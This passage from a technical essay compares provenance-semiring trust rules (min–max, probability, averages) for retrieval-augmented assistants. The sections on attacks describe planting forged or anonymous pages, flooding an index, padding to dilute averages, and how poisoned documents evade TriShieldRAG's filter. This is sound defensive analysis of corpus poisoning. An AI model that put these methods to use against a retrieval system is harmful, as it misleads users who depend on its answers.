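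The semiring laws permit this difference because they don't require $x \cdot x = x$. A similar difficulty appears in work on ontologies, which are collections of facts and general rules about a domain. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza, 2023) shows that its method for attaching provenance to ontologies reproduces min–max and access-control calculations under certain conditions, but not a product-based calculation of the same kind. The paper proves its main guarantees for semirings in which adding a value to itself or multiplying it by itself leaves it unchanged.

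One remedy is to reduce the record to its minimal witnesses before multiplying. Each source then counts once per derivation, and equivalent positive queries give the same result. But the software can no longer calculate the value step by step as the query runs, because it has to keep the sets of sources until the end.

### The minimum over everything

The value 0.3 comes from a rule that takes the minimum for both joint and alternative use. This rule also forms a semiring if absent rows get a special mark, as they do in lineage, so the factorisation theorem applies to it too.

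Taking the minimum over everything corresponds to lineage, so it gives the same result whether or not an output could be derived without its least trusted source. Green (2009) illustrates this limitation in *Collaborative Data Sharing with Mappings and Provenance* with the outputs (D, E) and (F, E). If row $y$ has trust 0.9 and row $z$ has trust 0.3, the minimum over everything gives both outputs 0.3. Min–max gives (D, E) 0.9, because it can be derived without row $z$, and (F, E) 0.3.

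Tannen likens recording only joint use to keeping a log, and thinks that judging trust also requires recording the alternatives. Under a rule that ignores alternatives, a corroborating source can lower an answer's trust value but never raise it. For example, the pump answer would have scored higher, at 0.8, if the retriever had missed the post.

The low score is appropriate when nobody knows how the system combined its sources, as with a language model that has read all three texts. This is why the labels for language-model agents, discussed later, usually follow this rule.

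### Probability

Ordinary arithmetic gives $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.02$, which cannot be a probability. It is the expected number of derivations whose sources are all reliable, and it exceeds 1 because both derivations may hold at once. The probability that at least one of them holds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.72)(1 - 0.3) = 1 - 0.28 \times 0.7 = 0.804.$$

The forum post now raises the result, but by less than its value of 0.3 might suggest, because it only matters in the 28% of cases where the register or the manual is unreliable. The result of 0.804 is a lower bound on the probability that the answer is true, because the pump may still tolerate 10 bar even if all the support for the answer fails.

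It is tempting to turn this calculation into a general rule with $a \cdot b$ for joint use and $a + b - ab$ for alternatives. The rule works for $rm + f$ because each source occurs once. Suppose instead that the post states the pressure limit for the housing and does not mention the pump. The post then needs the register just as the manual does, and the record is $rm + rf$. The two derivations have probabilities 0.72 and 0.27, and the rule gives

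$$1 - 0.28 \times 0.73 = 0.7956.$$

This is too high. The register is reliable with probability 0.9, and only then do the manual and the post matter. The correct result is

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.2 \times 0.7) = 0.9 \times 0.86 = 0.774.$$

The rule has treated the register as two independent registers, one of which could be right while the other is wrong. The error grows with more derivations. If there is no manual and ten independent posts, each with value 0.3, supply a limit for the housing, the rule gives about 0.957. The correct probability is about 0.875, and no number of posts can raise it above 0.9, the register's own value, because every derivation depends on the register.

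The two operations violate the distributive law. Combining $b$ and $c$ first and then multiplying by $a$ gives $ab + ac - abc$, but multiplying first and then combining gives $ab + ac - a^2bc$. The operations therefore don't form a semiring, and two equivalent queries can produce different values. No pair of formulas can always compute the correct probability from the individual probabilities alone. If two sources are each reliable half the time, both are reliable with probability 0.25 when they are independent, but with probability 0.5 when they are the same source. The inputs are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so any formula that uses only those numbers gives the same result for both.

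The solution is to keep the record symbolic until the last step. *Querying Data Provenance* (Karvounarakis, Ives and Tannen, 2010) gives each source an event, such as "the register is reliable", and uses intersection for joint use and union for alternatives. These operations do form a semiring. The last step is to calculate the probability of the resulting event, which requires the whole expression.

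Sen and colleagues illustrate the step with a query for cities where at least two employees work. Three employees are recorded in Paris, and the probabilities that their records are correct are 0.3, 1 and 0.8. Treating the three possible pairs as independent gives a probability of about 0.894 that Paris qualifies. But one record is certain to be correct, so Paris qualifies if at least one of the other two is correct, and the actual probability is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.86$.

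Their software, ProvSQL, first checks whether each source occurs only once in the record. If so, calculating the probability takes time proportional to the record's length. The expression $r(m + f)$ passes this test, but the equivalent $rm + rf$ does not. If the test fails, the software looks for a tree-like structure it can use. As a last resort, it passes the expression to a program that compiles it into a form whose probability is easy to calculate, but this form can be exponentially larger than the original.

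The general problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This is a serious obstacle for large databases, but a much smaller one for an assistant that answers from a few documents. Ten sources have only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of reliable and unreliable, and a computer can check them all. Thirty sources have more than a billion, so random sampling becomes attractive. With 10,000 draws, it would estimate the 0.774 above with a standard error of about 0.004.

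The assumption of independence is usually a bigger concern than the amount of computation. Without it, the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 are compatible with any probability from 0.7 to 1 for $rm + f$. The probability is 0.7 if the register and the manual never fail together and the post is reliable only when both of them are. It is 1 if the register fails only when the manual does and the post is reliable whenever the manual fails. Min–max also gives the exact probability in one special case, when the failure of a source implies that every source with a lower value fails too.

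### Earlier algebras of trust

Researchers on computer networks and the web had come across the same algebra when they asked how far to trust a stranger recommended by others. Passing trust along a chain of recommendations resembles joint use, and having several chains lead to the same person resembles alternative use.

Richardson, Agrawal and Domingos (2003), in *Trust Management for the Semantic Web*, let each user rate a few others and derived the remaining ratings from paths between users. One method lists every path and combines the results. The other needs no central list, because each user repeatedly combines their neighbours' ratings. The paper's condition for the two methods to agree includes the distributive law, which databases need for much the same reason when they rearrange a query. Multiplying ratings along each path and taking the maximum across paths satisfies the condition.

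*On Trust Models and Trust Evaluation Metrics for Ad Hoc Networks* (Theodorakopoulos and Baras, 2006) models trust in networks of devices that have no central authority. Each opinion has two parts, a trust value and a confidence in that value. One of the paper's semirings multiplies both parts along a path and, where several paths meet, keeps the opinion with the highest confidence. A trust value of 0.4 held with high confidence therefore overrides one of 0.9 held with low confidence. If two opinions have equal confidence, the semiring keeps the one with the higher trust value. The distributive law holds as long as all confidences are above zero. In document retrieval, the confidence value would distinguish a publisher with a long, mixed record from one that nobody has checked.

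Jøsang's subjective logic, which he set out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), makes a similar distinction with three numbers that add up to 1: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. Discounting adjusts a source's opinion for one's trust in the source. If $b_1$ is one's belief in the source and $(b_2, d_2, u_2)$ its opinion, the result has belief $b_1b_2$ and disbelief $b_1d_2$, and the rest is uncertainty. Fusion combines two independent opinions on the same matter:

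$$b = \frac{b_1u_2 + b_2u_1}{u_1 + u_2 - u_1u_2}, \qquad u = \frac{u_1u_2}{u_1 + u_2 - u_1u_2}.$$

Discounting does not distribute over fusion, as the housing example shows. Let the opinion about the register have belief 0.5 and uncertainty 0.5, and let the manual and the post each have belief 0.8 and uncertainty 0.2. Fusing the manual and the post first gives a belief of 0.89, and discounting by the register reduces it to 0.44. Discounting each of them first gives two opinions with belief 0.4 and uncertainty 0.6, and fusing these gives a belief of 0.57.

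The second calculation counts the register twice, as the faulty probability rule did with $rm + rf$. Subjective logic is therefore not a semiring under these two operations, and it is not safe to substitute its opinions into a stored polynomial. An analyst can still use it if the expression can be rewritten so that each source occurs only once, as in $r(m + f)$. Some records cannot be rewritten this way. For example, "at least two of these three sources" cannot be expressed with "and" and "or" without repeating a source.

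### What an attacker can do to each rule

An attacker of the pump assistant might plant an anonymous page, with trust value 0.05, that also says the pump may run at 10 bar. In a second attack, someone might forge an official bulletin with the same message, and the system gives it a trust value of 0.95. Each page adds an alternative derivation to $rm + f$.

| Rule | Before the attack | With the anonymous page | With the forged bulletin |
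|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Product with maximum | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Probability | 0.804 | 0.814 | 0.990 |
| Minimum over everything | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

Under the minimum over everything, adding a source, such as the forged bulletin, cannot raise an answer's trust value. But anyone who can get a page retrieved can lower the value, even with a page that agrees with the answer. If the assistant refuses to answer below some cut-off, an attacker can stop it from answering questions on a subject by flooding the index with worthless pages about it. An operator can prevent this by excluding low-trust sources before the assistant reads them. The pump answer scores 0.8 without the forum post and the anonymous page, but the operator loses whatever the excluded sources might have contributed.

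Under min–max and the product rule, an attacker gains little by adding worthless pages, however many there are. If every derivation the attacker adds needs a source with value at most 0.05, none can score above 0.05, and they do not change the maximum if a better derivation exists. Under the probability rule, each page raises the value a little, and these gains can accumulate past 0.05 if the pages are treated as independent, a problem discussed later under repeated sources.

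A single source with an undeserved high value sets the maximum, and the quality of all the other evidence is then irrelevant. The damage is greater when the forgery supports a false answer. Suppose the bulletin states that the pump must not exceed 6 bar. The answer "no" now scores 0.95 and "yes" scores 0.8, so a system that settles conflicts by the higher score, as Orchestra's ranked policies did, will choose "no". The false answer scores slightly lower if it also depends on a genuine source. A forged manual with value 0.95 still needs the register to identify the housing, which limits the score to 0.9 under min–max and 0.855 under the product rule, still high enough to beat the true answer.

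The stored polynomial can be used to test for this weakness by setting each source to 0 in turn, recalculating the value, and keeping the lowest result. Under min–max, "no" falls to 0 when the bulletin is removed, while "yes" never falls below 0.3, because the post still supports it when the register or the manual is removed. The test therefore changes the decision to "yes". It needs only one recalculation per source, but it gives a score of 0 to any answer that rests on a single document, including a genuine notice from the regulator. A forger can also pass the test by planting two documents that appear unrelated.

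## Averaging trust, and how padding raises the average

Someone with several trust values for one answer will probably want to average them. For the pump answer, the mean of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 is about 0.67, a seemingly reasonable compromise between the engineer's 0.3 and the colleague's 0.8. The mean also limits the effect of one forgery. The forged bulletin, with a trust value of 0.95, determined the min–max score on its own, but adding it to the other three sources raises the mean only from 0.67 to 0.74.

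Several of the scores researchers have proposed for RAG are averages of some kind. But the mean breaks two of the semiring laws, and it lets an attacker raise a claim's score without adding evidence for it.

### The order of averaging changes the result

Suppose three sources with trust values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 support a claim, and a pipeline merges them two at a time. Write $a \oplus b$ for $(a+b)/2$. Then

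$$(0.9 \oplus 0.3) \oplus 0.3 = 0.6 \oplus 0.3 = 0.45,$$
$$0.9 \oplus (0.3 \oplus 0.3) = 0.9 \oplus 0.3 = 0.6.$$

Averaging all three at once gives 0.5. Each merge halves the weight of its inputs, so a source that joins at the last step counts for half the total. A system that summarises documents in batches and then averages the batches' scores has this problem whenever the batches differ in size. Database software treats $(R \cup S) \cup T$ and $R \cup (S \cup T)$ as the same query, so the trust value would depend on which one it runs.

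The mean also has no identity element. An identity $e$ would have to satisfy $(a+e)/2 = a$ for every $a$, which means $e = a$, and no single number equals every $a$. So no value assigned to absent rows would leave every other trust value unchanged. If absent rows got 0, merging a table with an empty one would halve the trust value of every row.

The other laws hold. The mean of two numbers doesn't depend on their order, and multiplication distributes over the mean, since $a(b+c)/2 = (ab+ac)/2$. Both failures come from dividing too early.

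### Carrying a sum and a count

The fix is to keep a pair $(s, n)$ for each intermediate result, where $s$ is the sum of the trust values so far and $n$ is the number of values. Pairs add component by component, in any order, and $(0, 0)$ is the identity. The three sources above give $(0.9, 1) + (0.3, 1) + (0.3, 1) = (1.5, 3)$, and dividing $s$ by $n$ at the end gives 0.5.

*Data Cube*, a 1990s database paper by Gray and colleagues, uses this distinction to classify summary functions. Software can compute the minimum, maximum, sum or count of a dataset from the same function's results on its parts. For an average, it needs both the sum and the count of each part, which is still a record of fixed size. For a median, no fixed-size record of each part is enough. The average is also easier to update than the maximum when someone withdraws a source. The software subtracts the source's value from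 the sum and 1 from the count, whereas if the source held the maximum, it must search the remaining data for the new one.

Pairs can also handle joint use if we multiply them component by component. They then form a commutative semiring, so an operator can substitute them into a stored polynomial. The pump's $rm + f$ becomes $(0.72, 1) + (0.3, 1) = (1.02, 2)$. The first component is the expected number of reliable derivations from the previous section, and dividing it by 2 gives 0.51, the average reliability of a derivation. This is lower than the 0.67 for the three sources because the register and the manual now count as one derivation, which needs both of them. The division is not a homomorphism, so a later step that continues the calculation should receive $(1.02, 2)$, not 0.51.

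Even with this repair, we have to decide what to count. Depending on the query plan, the software may record the same result as $ab + ac$ or as $a(b + c)$. If $a = 0.9$ and $b = c = 0.3$, the mean over the tokens as written is 0.6 for the first expression and 0.5 for the second. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that a data policy must not refer to the polynomial's form. The system it presents enforces rules such as "average quantity at most 30" on queries that AI agents write. It defines each rule over the list of products in the multiplied-out polynomial and carries the necessary sums and counts through the query with almost no overhead.

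A roundabout query can still change the list of products being averaged. The earlier annotations $x$ and $x^2 + xy$ described the same row, but with $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.9$ their averages are 0.8 and 0.68.

### Provenance for averages

A technician may also want an average of the data, such as the mean pressure limit in several manuals. Withdrawing one manual then changes the number in the answer without removing the answer. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* proves that annotations on rows cannot express this change.

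The proof uses a table with two rows, containing 10 and 20, with tokens $x$ and $y$. A query computes the maximum. If only the first row exists, the result is 10, so the result table must contain a row "10" annotated with some polynomial $p(x, y)$. This polynomial must be true when $x$ is true and $y$ is false. When both are true, the maximum is 20, so $p$ must be false. But a polynomial built from "and" and "or" cannot change from true to false when another input becomes true.

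The paper's solution is to put provenance inside the value. If three employees earn 20, 10 and 15, and their rows have tokens $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the total is

$$p_1 \otimes 20 + p_2 \otimes 10 + p_3 \otimes 15.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ attaches a token to a number without calculating anything. If the rows occur 2, 3 and 1 times, the total is 2 × 20 + 3 × 10 + 1 × 15 = 85. Setting $p_3$ to 0 removes the third employee. The expression grows in proportion to the number of rows, while a list of the totals for every possible set of deletions could double in length with each new row.

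An average is a sum divided by a count, so the same method works for a mean of trust values. The numerator for the pump is $r \otimes 0.9 + m \otimes 0.8 + f \otimes 0.3$, and the denominator is $r \otimes 1 + m \otimes 1 + f \otimes 1$. If the regulator withdraws the register, setting $r$ to 0 gives a mean of 1.1 / 2 = 0.55.

This works because the tokens stand for numbers of copies. With yes-or-no annotations, sums become meaningless. Adding "true $\otimes$ 2" to itself gives "true $\otimes$ 4", but it also gives "true $\otimes$ 2", since "true or true" is "true". The same happens in any semiring where $a + a = a$, including min–max. The paper therefore combines security levels with counts, so that in one of its examples a user with top-secret clearance sees a total of 70 and a user with secret clearance sees 40. *Efficient Uncertainty Tracking for Complex Queries with Attribute-level Bounds*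 (2021) points out that in most provenance semirings the expression does not reduce to a number until someone substitutes values for the tokens.

Cut-offs cause more trouble. Suppose a pipeline keeps a claim only if the mean trust of its sources is at least 0.65. A claim whose only source is the register passes at 0.9, but if the forum post also supports it, the mean falls to 0.6 and the pipeline drops the claim. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* keeps the comparison in the record as a symbol, which becomes 1 or 0 once the values are known. The record stays correct, but the earlier integrity check fails for queries with such comparisons, as it does for queries that contain "not".

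### Dilution

The sum-and-count repair makes the average well defined, but the average still includes retrieved documents unrelated to the claim, which is the more serious problem.

Suppose the pump answer rests on the forum post alone, with trust value 0.3, and the retriever also returns two documents with trust value 0.9 that describe the pump's paint and its warranty. The mean is (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.70, although the evidence for 10 bar is still one stranger's post. In general, adding $k$ irrelevant documents of trust $h$ to a source of trust $t$ gives a mean of

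$$h - \frac{h - t}{k + 1},$$

which approaches $h$ as $k$ grows. Five such documents would lift the post to a cut-off of 0.8.

An attacker doesn't need to write this padding, because genuine documents work and any well-documented subject has plenty. An operator may even add it unintentionally by raising the number of documents the system retrieves. With fifty documents at 0.9 and one hostile document at 0, the mean is 0.88. The hostile document lowers the mean by less than 0.02, but if it is the only one that addresses the question, it probably decides the answer.

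The mean also penalises weak corroboration. The register and the manual average 0.85, but adding the post, which agrees with them, lowers the mean to 0.67. An irrelevant page from the regulator would have raised the mean.

Min–max gives the post's claim 0.3 however much padding there is, but only because the polynomial for that claim is just $f$. If a system listed every retrieved document as alternative support, min–max would do worse than the mean, since a single irrelevant document at 0.9 would raise the result to 0.9. The protection comes from recording which sources support the claim, and averaging over only those sources would also keep irrelevant documents from affecting the result.

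### Weights, medians and trimmed means

Weighting each document by its relevance to the question limits the effect of padding only if the padding has low relevance. If the post has relevance 0.9 and the two padding documents have 0.1 each, the weighted mean is 0.45 / 1.1, or about 0.41, well below the unweighted 0.70. But relevance usually measures similarity to the question, and a page about the same pump's operating temperature could easily score 0.8. Two such pages would raise the weighted mean to 0.68. Weights for how strongly each document supports the claim would work better, but they would already make up most of a provenance record.

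Some systems rank documents by adding trust and relevance together. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) examines one that ranks an AI agent's stored memories this way. With weight $w_s$ on similarity to the question and $w_t$ on trust, and all else equal, an untrusted memory outranks a trusted one if its lead in similarity is more than $w_t / w_s$ times its deficit in trust. In the released configuration, that margin was too small for trust to have any effect. Trust has more influence in Li and Chen's scheme, which gives trust a weight of 0.6 and similarity 0.4, so a document that leads by more than two thirds in trust always ranks higher. Multiplying trust by similarity, as in the re-ranking scheme for health documents, gives a document with trust 0 a score of 0 however similar it is.

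Statisticians would suggest a median or a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. They compare these methods by breakdown point, the share of the data that an adversary must control to push the result arbitrarily far. A mean has a breakdown point of 0, because one extreme value is enough. A mean that trims 10% from each end has a breakdown point of 10%, and a median has 50%. Since trust values lie between 0 and 1, replacing one of $n$ values can move a mean by at most $1/n$, so the mean is less fragile here than its breakdown point suggests.

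Against dilution, however, these methods make matters worse:

| Rule | Breakdown point | One source at 0.3, two at 0.9 | One source at 0, fifty at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Mean with 10% trimmed from each end | 10% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Median | 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

(With only three values, trimming 10% removes none.) The hostile document's trust value is an outlier, so the trimmed mean excludes it and it barely affects the median. Robust statistics suit data where most values measure the same thing and an unusual one is probably an error. Here, each of the fifty-one trust values describes a different document, and the unusual one may belong to the document that matters. Medians are more useful one step earlier, when many people rate the same publisher and a few of them are dishonest.

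### Agreement as a substitute for provenance

If a system does not know where its documents came from, it can check whether they agree with one another. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, include both kinds of evidence in a weighted average:

$$\text{trust}(d) = 0.45\,\text{prov}(d) + 0.35\,c(d) + 0.20\,\text{rel}(d).$$

Here $\text{prov}$ is 1 for a curated source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for one tagged as poisoned. The term $c$ measures consistency with the other retrieved documents, and $\text{rel}$ is relevance. The system drops documents that score below 0.35. A curated document always passes, because its provenance alone contributes 0.45.

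A document can also pass with $\text{prov} = 0$, as long as $0.35c + 0.20\,\text{rel} \ge 0.35$. A fully relevant document then passes with a consistency of about 0.43, and a fully consistent one passes with no relevance. The lowest provenance value the system actually assigns is 0.1, and at that value a fully relevant document needs a consistency of only 0.30.

These are easy targets, because the consistency score is the fraction of a document's words that also occur in the other retrieved documents. In the three collections that Mohanty and colleagues tested, genuine passages averaged between 0.52 and 0.66 when no planted documents were present. If the retriever returns two copies of the same page, each copy has a consistency of 1 and passes regardless of its source. A contradiction barely lowers the score. "The pump may run at 10 bar" and "the pump may not run at 10 bar" share seven words,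 so the first sentence has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.875.

TriShieldRAG has two other defences. Before scoring, a filter checks each document for repetitive wording, stock phrases such as "verified records", and the user's exact question. It examines documents one at a time, so it cannot detect duplicates. After scoring, three language models from different companies read the remaining documents and vote on the answer.

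Mohanty and colleagues tested the whole system on 100 questions, with five planted documents for each, taken from an earlier study of such attacks. On a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, the attack succeeded 79% of the time without defences and 1% with them. Nearly all of this reduction came from the filter, because each planted document began by repeating the question. When the researchers left the question out and gave the documents ordinary titles, all 500 passed the filter. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time with the defences and 56% without. On a second collection, it succeeded 85% of the time with them and 86% without.

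The average had started to favour the planted documents, because documents written to support the same false claim share more words with one another than independent documents do. The planted documents overtook the genuine ones in consistency when they made up 21% of the retrieved set on the first collection, 25% on the second and 56% on the third. Mohanty and colleagues had expected this to happen at 50%. The test also helped the defence by tagging the planted documents, which cut their provenance value to 0.1. Genuine documents got 0.5, which gave them an advantage of 0.18 in the final score. A real system would have this advantage only if it already knew which documents were planted.

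The vote did not help either, because all three models read the same documents. When every retrieved document was planted, the models' average agreement was 0.96 and the attack succeeded 99% of the time. When the models disagree, the system discards the least trusted third of the documents. Mohanty and colleagues say this tends to remove the genuine ones, and they attribute the extra harm on the first collection to it. Their controlled test doesn't fit this explanation very well. In that test, the system discarded a genuine document on 11 of 100 questions when nothing was planted, but on none when planted documents made up 60% or more of the set.

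### Trust that spreads between documents

Comparing claims is a better measure of agreement than counting words. Qian, Li and Wang (2025), in *ClaimTrust*, had a language model extract 2,173 factual claims from 814 political news articles, some real and some fake, and found 965 pairs of claims that supported or contradicted each other. They then calculated trust with a method adapted from PageRank, Google's early algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. Each article starts at $s^0 = 0.5$, or at 1 if someone has marked it as trusted, and the software repeats the update

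$$s \leftarrow 0.15\,s^0 + 0.85 \cdot \frac{P - N + 1}{2}$$

until the scores settle. $P$ is the weighted average score of the articles that support this one, and $N$ is that of the articles that contradict it. Either is 0 if there are none.

Two unknown articles that support each other and have no other links share a score that satisfies $s = 0.075 + 0.425(s + 1)$, so $s = 0.5 / 0.575 \approx 0.8696$. The sample output in the paper lists this score for four articles. An article that someone has marked as trusted, but that no other article mentions, scores $0.15 + 0.425 = 0.575$, so the two unknown articles rank above it.

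The evidence that ClaimTrust improves answers is thin. The expected answer appeared in three of the 200 test responses (1.5%), both with and without the trust scores. The average mark given by a language model that graded the responses rose from 0.365 without the scores to 0.406 with them. Qian and colleagues give no figures for how well the scores separate the real articles from the fake ones.

Li and Chen's method, which spreads users' ratings over a graph of related documents, avoids part of this problem because agreement alone doesn't earn a high score. It is nevertheless an averaging method. Setting the derivative of their penalty to zero shows that the score of an unrated document is

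$$\tau_i = \frac{\sum_{\text{support}} w_{ij}\,\tau_j + \sum_{\text{conflict}} w_{ij}\,(1 - \tau_j)}{\sum w_{ij}},$$

a weighted mean over its neighbours, in which a contradicting neighbour counts as $1 - \tau_j$. This allows dilution within a document. Suppose a trusted page with score 0.9 contradicts a false one, which by itself would put the false page at 0.1. If its author adds enough true statements to earn supporting links of equal weight from four other pages at 0.9, and those pages keep their scores, the false page rises to (0.1 + 3.6) / 5 = 0.74.

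Li and Chen's results are much stronger than ClaimTrust's. They drew 300 questions from each of three standard collections and added false documents for half of the questions. With ratings for 30% of the documents, the share of factual documents among the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. The share of correct answers was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. In a smaller comparison, a system without trust scores answered 31% of the questions correctly. Using the ratings only for the rated documents raised this to 36%, and spreading them through the graph raised it to 49%.

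Some of that gain depends on a convenient set-up. Two of the collections don't record where documents came from, so Li and Chen invented source groups, each containing only factual or only false documents. Without those groups, the system in the smaller comparison answered 44% correctly, so most of the benefit remained. Li and Chen also simulated the ratings, and nobody tried to collect supporting links for the false documents.

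### When averaging works

Li and Chen also reversed some of the ratings at random. Even with 40% of the ratings wrong, the system did better than with no ratings. Averaging reduces the effect of these errors because each wrong rating shifts the result only a little, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

Random errors in trust estimates tend to cancel in a mean, but not in a minimum or maximum. Suppose ten honest sources all deserve a trust value of 0.8, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean of the ten estimates will typically be within about 0.03 of 0.8. If the errors follow a bell curve, the lowest estimate will be about 0.65 on average and the highest about 0.95. A rule that takes the maximum over many alternatives therefore tends to pick the most overrated source, even if nobody is trying to deceive the system.

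The mean also changes gradually. If one of the ten sources drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the mean falls to 0.74, while the minimum falls to 0.2. The mean is more useful for a chart that tracks the general quality of an index from month to month.

An operator can combine the two approaches by averaging ratings of each source before evaluating the polynomial. If ten users rate the publisher of the pump manual and their ratings average 0.8, that average can be the value of $m$ in $rm + f$. Because the average describes a single source, adding documents about paint and warranties doesn't change it, and the polynomial still records that the manual needs the register. However, averaging cancels errors in the ratings only if those errors are independent, which they aren't if one person submits all ten ratings from different accounts.

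## Many sources or one source repeated

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many different parties to gain influence, for example by submitting ten ratings from ten accounts or publishing the same claim on ten websites. The term dates from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which examined networks that keep copies of data on several participants' computers so that no single participant can destroy it. If one attacker runs all of those computers, the extra copies don't protect the data.

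Douceur asks how a computer can tell that two accounts belong to different parties when no central authority vouches for them. It could require each account to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the accounts don't all have to solve their puzzles at once, the attacker can solve them one after another and pass as any number. Letting accepted accounts vouch for new ones fails once the attacker holds enough accounts to do the vouching. Douceur concludes that without a central authority these attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

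An operator has such an authority if it indexes only publishers whose identities its staff have checked. An assistant that searches the open web lacks one, and counting distinct domain names is a poor substitute because one buyer can register many.

### What copies do to each rule

Suppose the forum post about the pump, with trust value 0.3, appears on $k$ websites under different names. A system that takes these for $k$ independent sources calculates the probability that at least one is reliable as $1 - 0.7^k$. A trust-weighted vote adds up their values, and min–max takes the largest:

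| Copies | Independent probability | Weight in a vote | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 13 | 0.99 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

If two honest sources, each with trust value 0.9, state that the pump may not run at 10 bar, their combined weight in the vote is 1.8. Six copies of the post would tie with them, and seven would outvote them.

A more careful calculation only delays this. Two reliable sources can't contradict each other, so we can rule out the cases in which both sides include a reliable source. The side less likely to consist entirely of unreliable sources is then more probable. The probability that both sources in the honest pair are unreliable is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. For k copies, wrongly treated as independent, the probability that all are unreliable is $0.7^k$, which drops below 0.01 at thirteen copies.

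Copies pull an average towards their own value. Four copies of the post would lower the mean for the pump answer from 0.67 to 0.48, so an attacker would do better to have a more trusted source repeat the claim. If a trade magazine with trust value 0.7 reprints the post once, the mean of the post and the reprint is 0.5. With five reprints it is 0.63. Averaging only the sources that support the claim prevents dilution by unrelated documents, but it doesn't help here because every reprint supports the claim.

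### Why the maximum ignores copies

The maximum has a property called idempotence, which means that $a + a = a$. Suppose a system combines trust values with an addition that is associative, commutative and idempotent. Commutativity lets us put equal values next to each other, associativity lets us add each group of equal values first, and idempotence reduces each group to a single value. For example,

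$$0.3 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9 + (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.9 + 0.3.$$

The result depends only on the set of values, so further copies with the same value add nothing.

Each of the other rules breaks one of these laws. The formula for independent probabilities, $a + b - ab$, is associative and commutative but not idempotent, since combining 0.3 with itself gives 0.51. The mean of two numbers is commutative and idempotent but not associative, so we can't group the copies and reduce them to one.

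Taking the maximum prevents copies from raising the trust value, but it also discards the added support from independent reports. Suppose four technicians each ran the pump at 10 bar and reported it independently, in posts with a trust value of 0.3 each. Together, their reports should have a trust value of 0.76, but the maximum is still 0.3, the same as for four copies of one post.

No cleverer idempotent addition avoids this. Assume that 0 leaves every value unchanged and that raising an input never lowers the result. Then for any $a \le b$,

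$$b = 0 + b \;\le\; a + b \;\le\; b + b = b,$$

so $a + b = b$. Under these assumptions the maximum is the only idempotent addition on the numbers from 0 to 1, and it never gives credit for corroboration.

A copy can also raise the maximum, but only if its value is higher than the original's. If the magazine reprints the post without checking it, and the system gives the reprint the magazine's value of 0.7, the claim's value rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

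### Reputation from a fixed viewpoint

Sybil attacks can also distort the sources' trust values if these come from links or ratings between participants. Cheng and Friedman (2005) show in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation rule can withstand these attacks. A symmetric rule uses only the pattern of links and ignores who the participants are.

An attacker could duplicate the whole network using invented accounts. The duplicate of the most respected participant would have the same position as the original, so a symmetric rule would have to give both the same score. ClaimTrust, which spreads trust between articles that support each other, is symmetric when nobody has marked any article as trusted, so duplicating the articles and their links would give each duplicate the same score as its original.

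Cheng and Friedman also give conditions under which asymmetric rules are Sybil-proof. These rules calculate reputation from one participant's viewpoint by following paths or flows of trust outwards. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman likewise calls full personalisation a necessary condition for a Sybil-proof system.

Under the product-with-maximum rule, measuring trust from a fixed viewpoint limits the scores that fake accounts can reach. Suppose an operator gives a publisher a trust value of 0.5, and the publisher invents a hundred accounts that all give each other 1.0. If nobody honest has endorsed those accounts, every path from the operator to any of them goes through the link with value 0.5. Each further link multiplies the path's value by at most 1, so no path can exceed 0.5, and neither can an account's score, which is the maximum over its paths. Treating the paths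 as independent would remove this limit, because four paths of value 0.5 through the same link would combine to give $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 0.94.

A limit on each account's score may still not be enough. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman's definitions consider invented accounts one at a time. One definition requires that no invented account score higher than the attacker, and the other that none overtake a participant who previously ranked above the attacker. Stannat and colleagues consider the invented accounts' total score instead. In their example, a rule scores each account by the largest flow of trust that can reach it through links of limited capacity. No invented account scores higher than the attacker, but each can match the attacker's score, so their total grows without limit as the attacker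 adds accounts.

A hundred documents from the same publisher might each correctly receive a trust value of 0.5, but an assistant can't tell from those values whether to count the documents as one source or a hundred.

### Mapping copies to their root

An evidence root is the original observation or document that several reports derive from. An operator who knows the roots can correct the provenance polynomial simply by replacing each copy's token with its root's token before substituting trust values.

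With four copies of the forum post, the record of the pump answer is $rm + f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4$. Treating the copies as independent gives a probability of $1 - 0.28 \times 0.7^4$, or about 0.933. Replacing each $f_i$ with $f$ turns the record into $rm + 4f$. The four terms now stand for the same event, "the post is reliable", so the probability returns to 0.804. Replacing tokens is a homomorphism, so the operator can do this to stored polynomials without rerunning any query. A vote or an average would still count the post four times, so for these rules the operator must also drop the coefficient 4.

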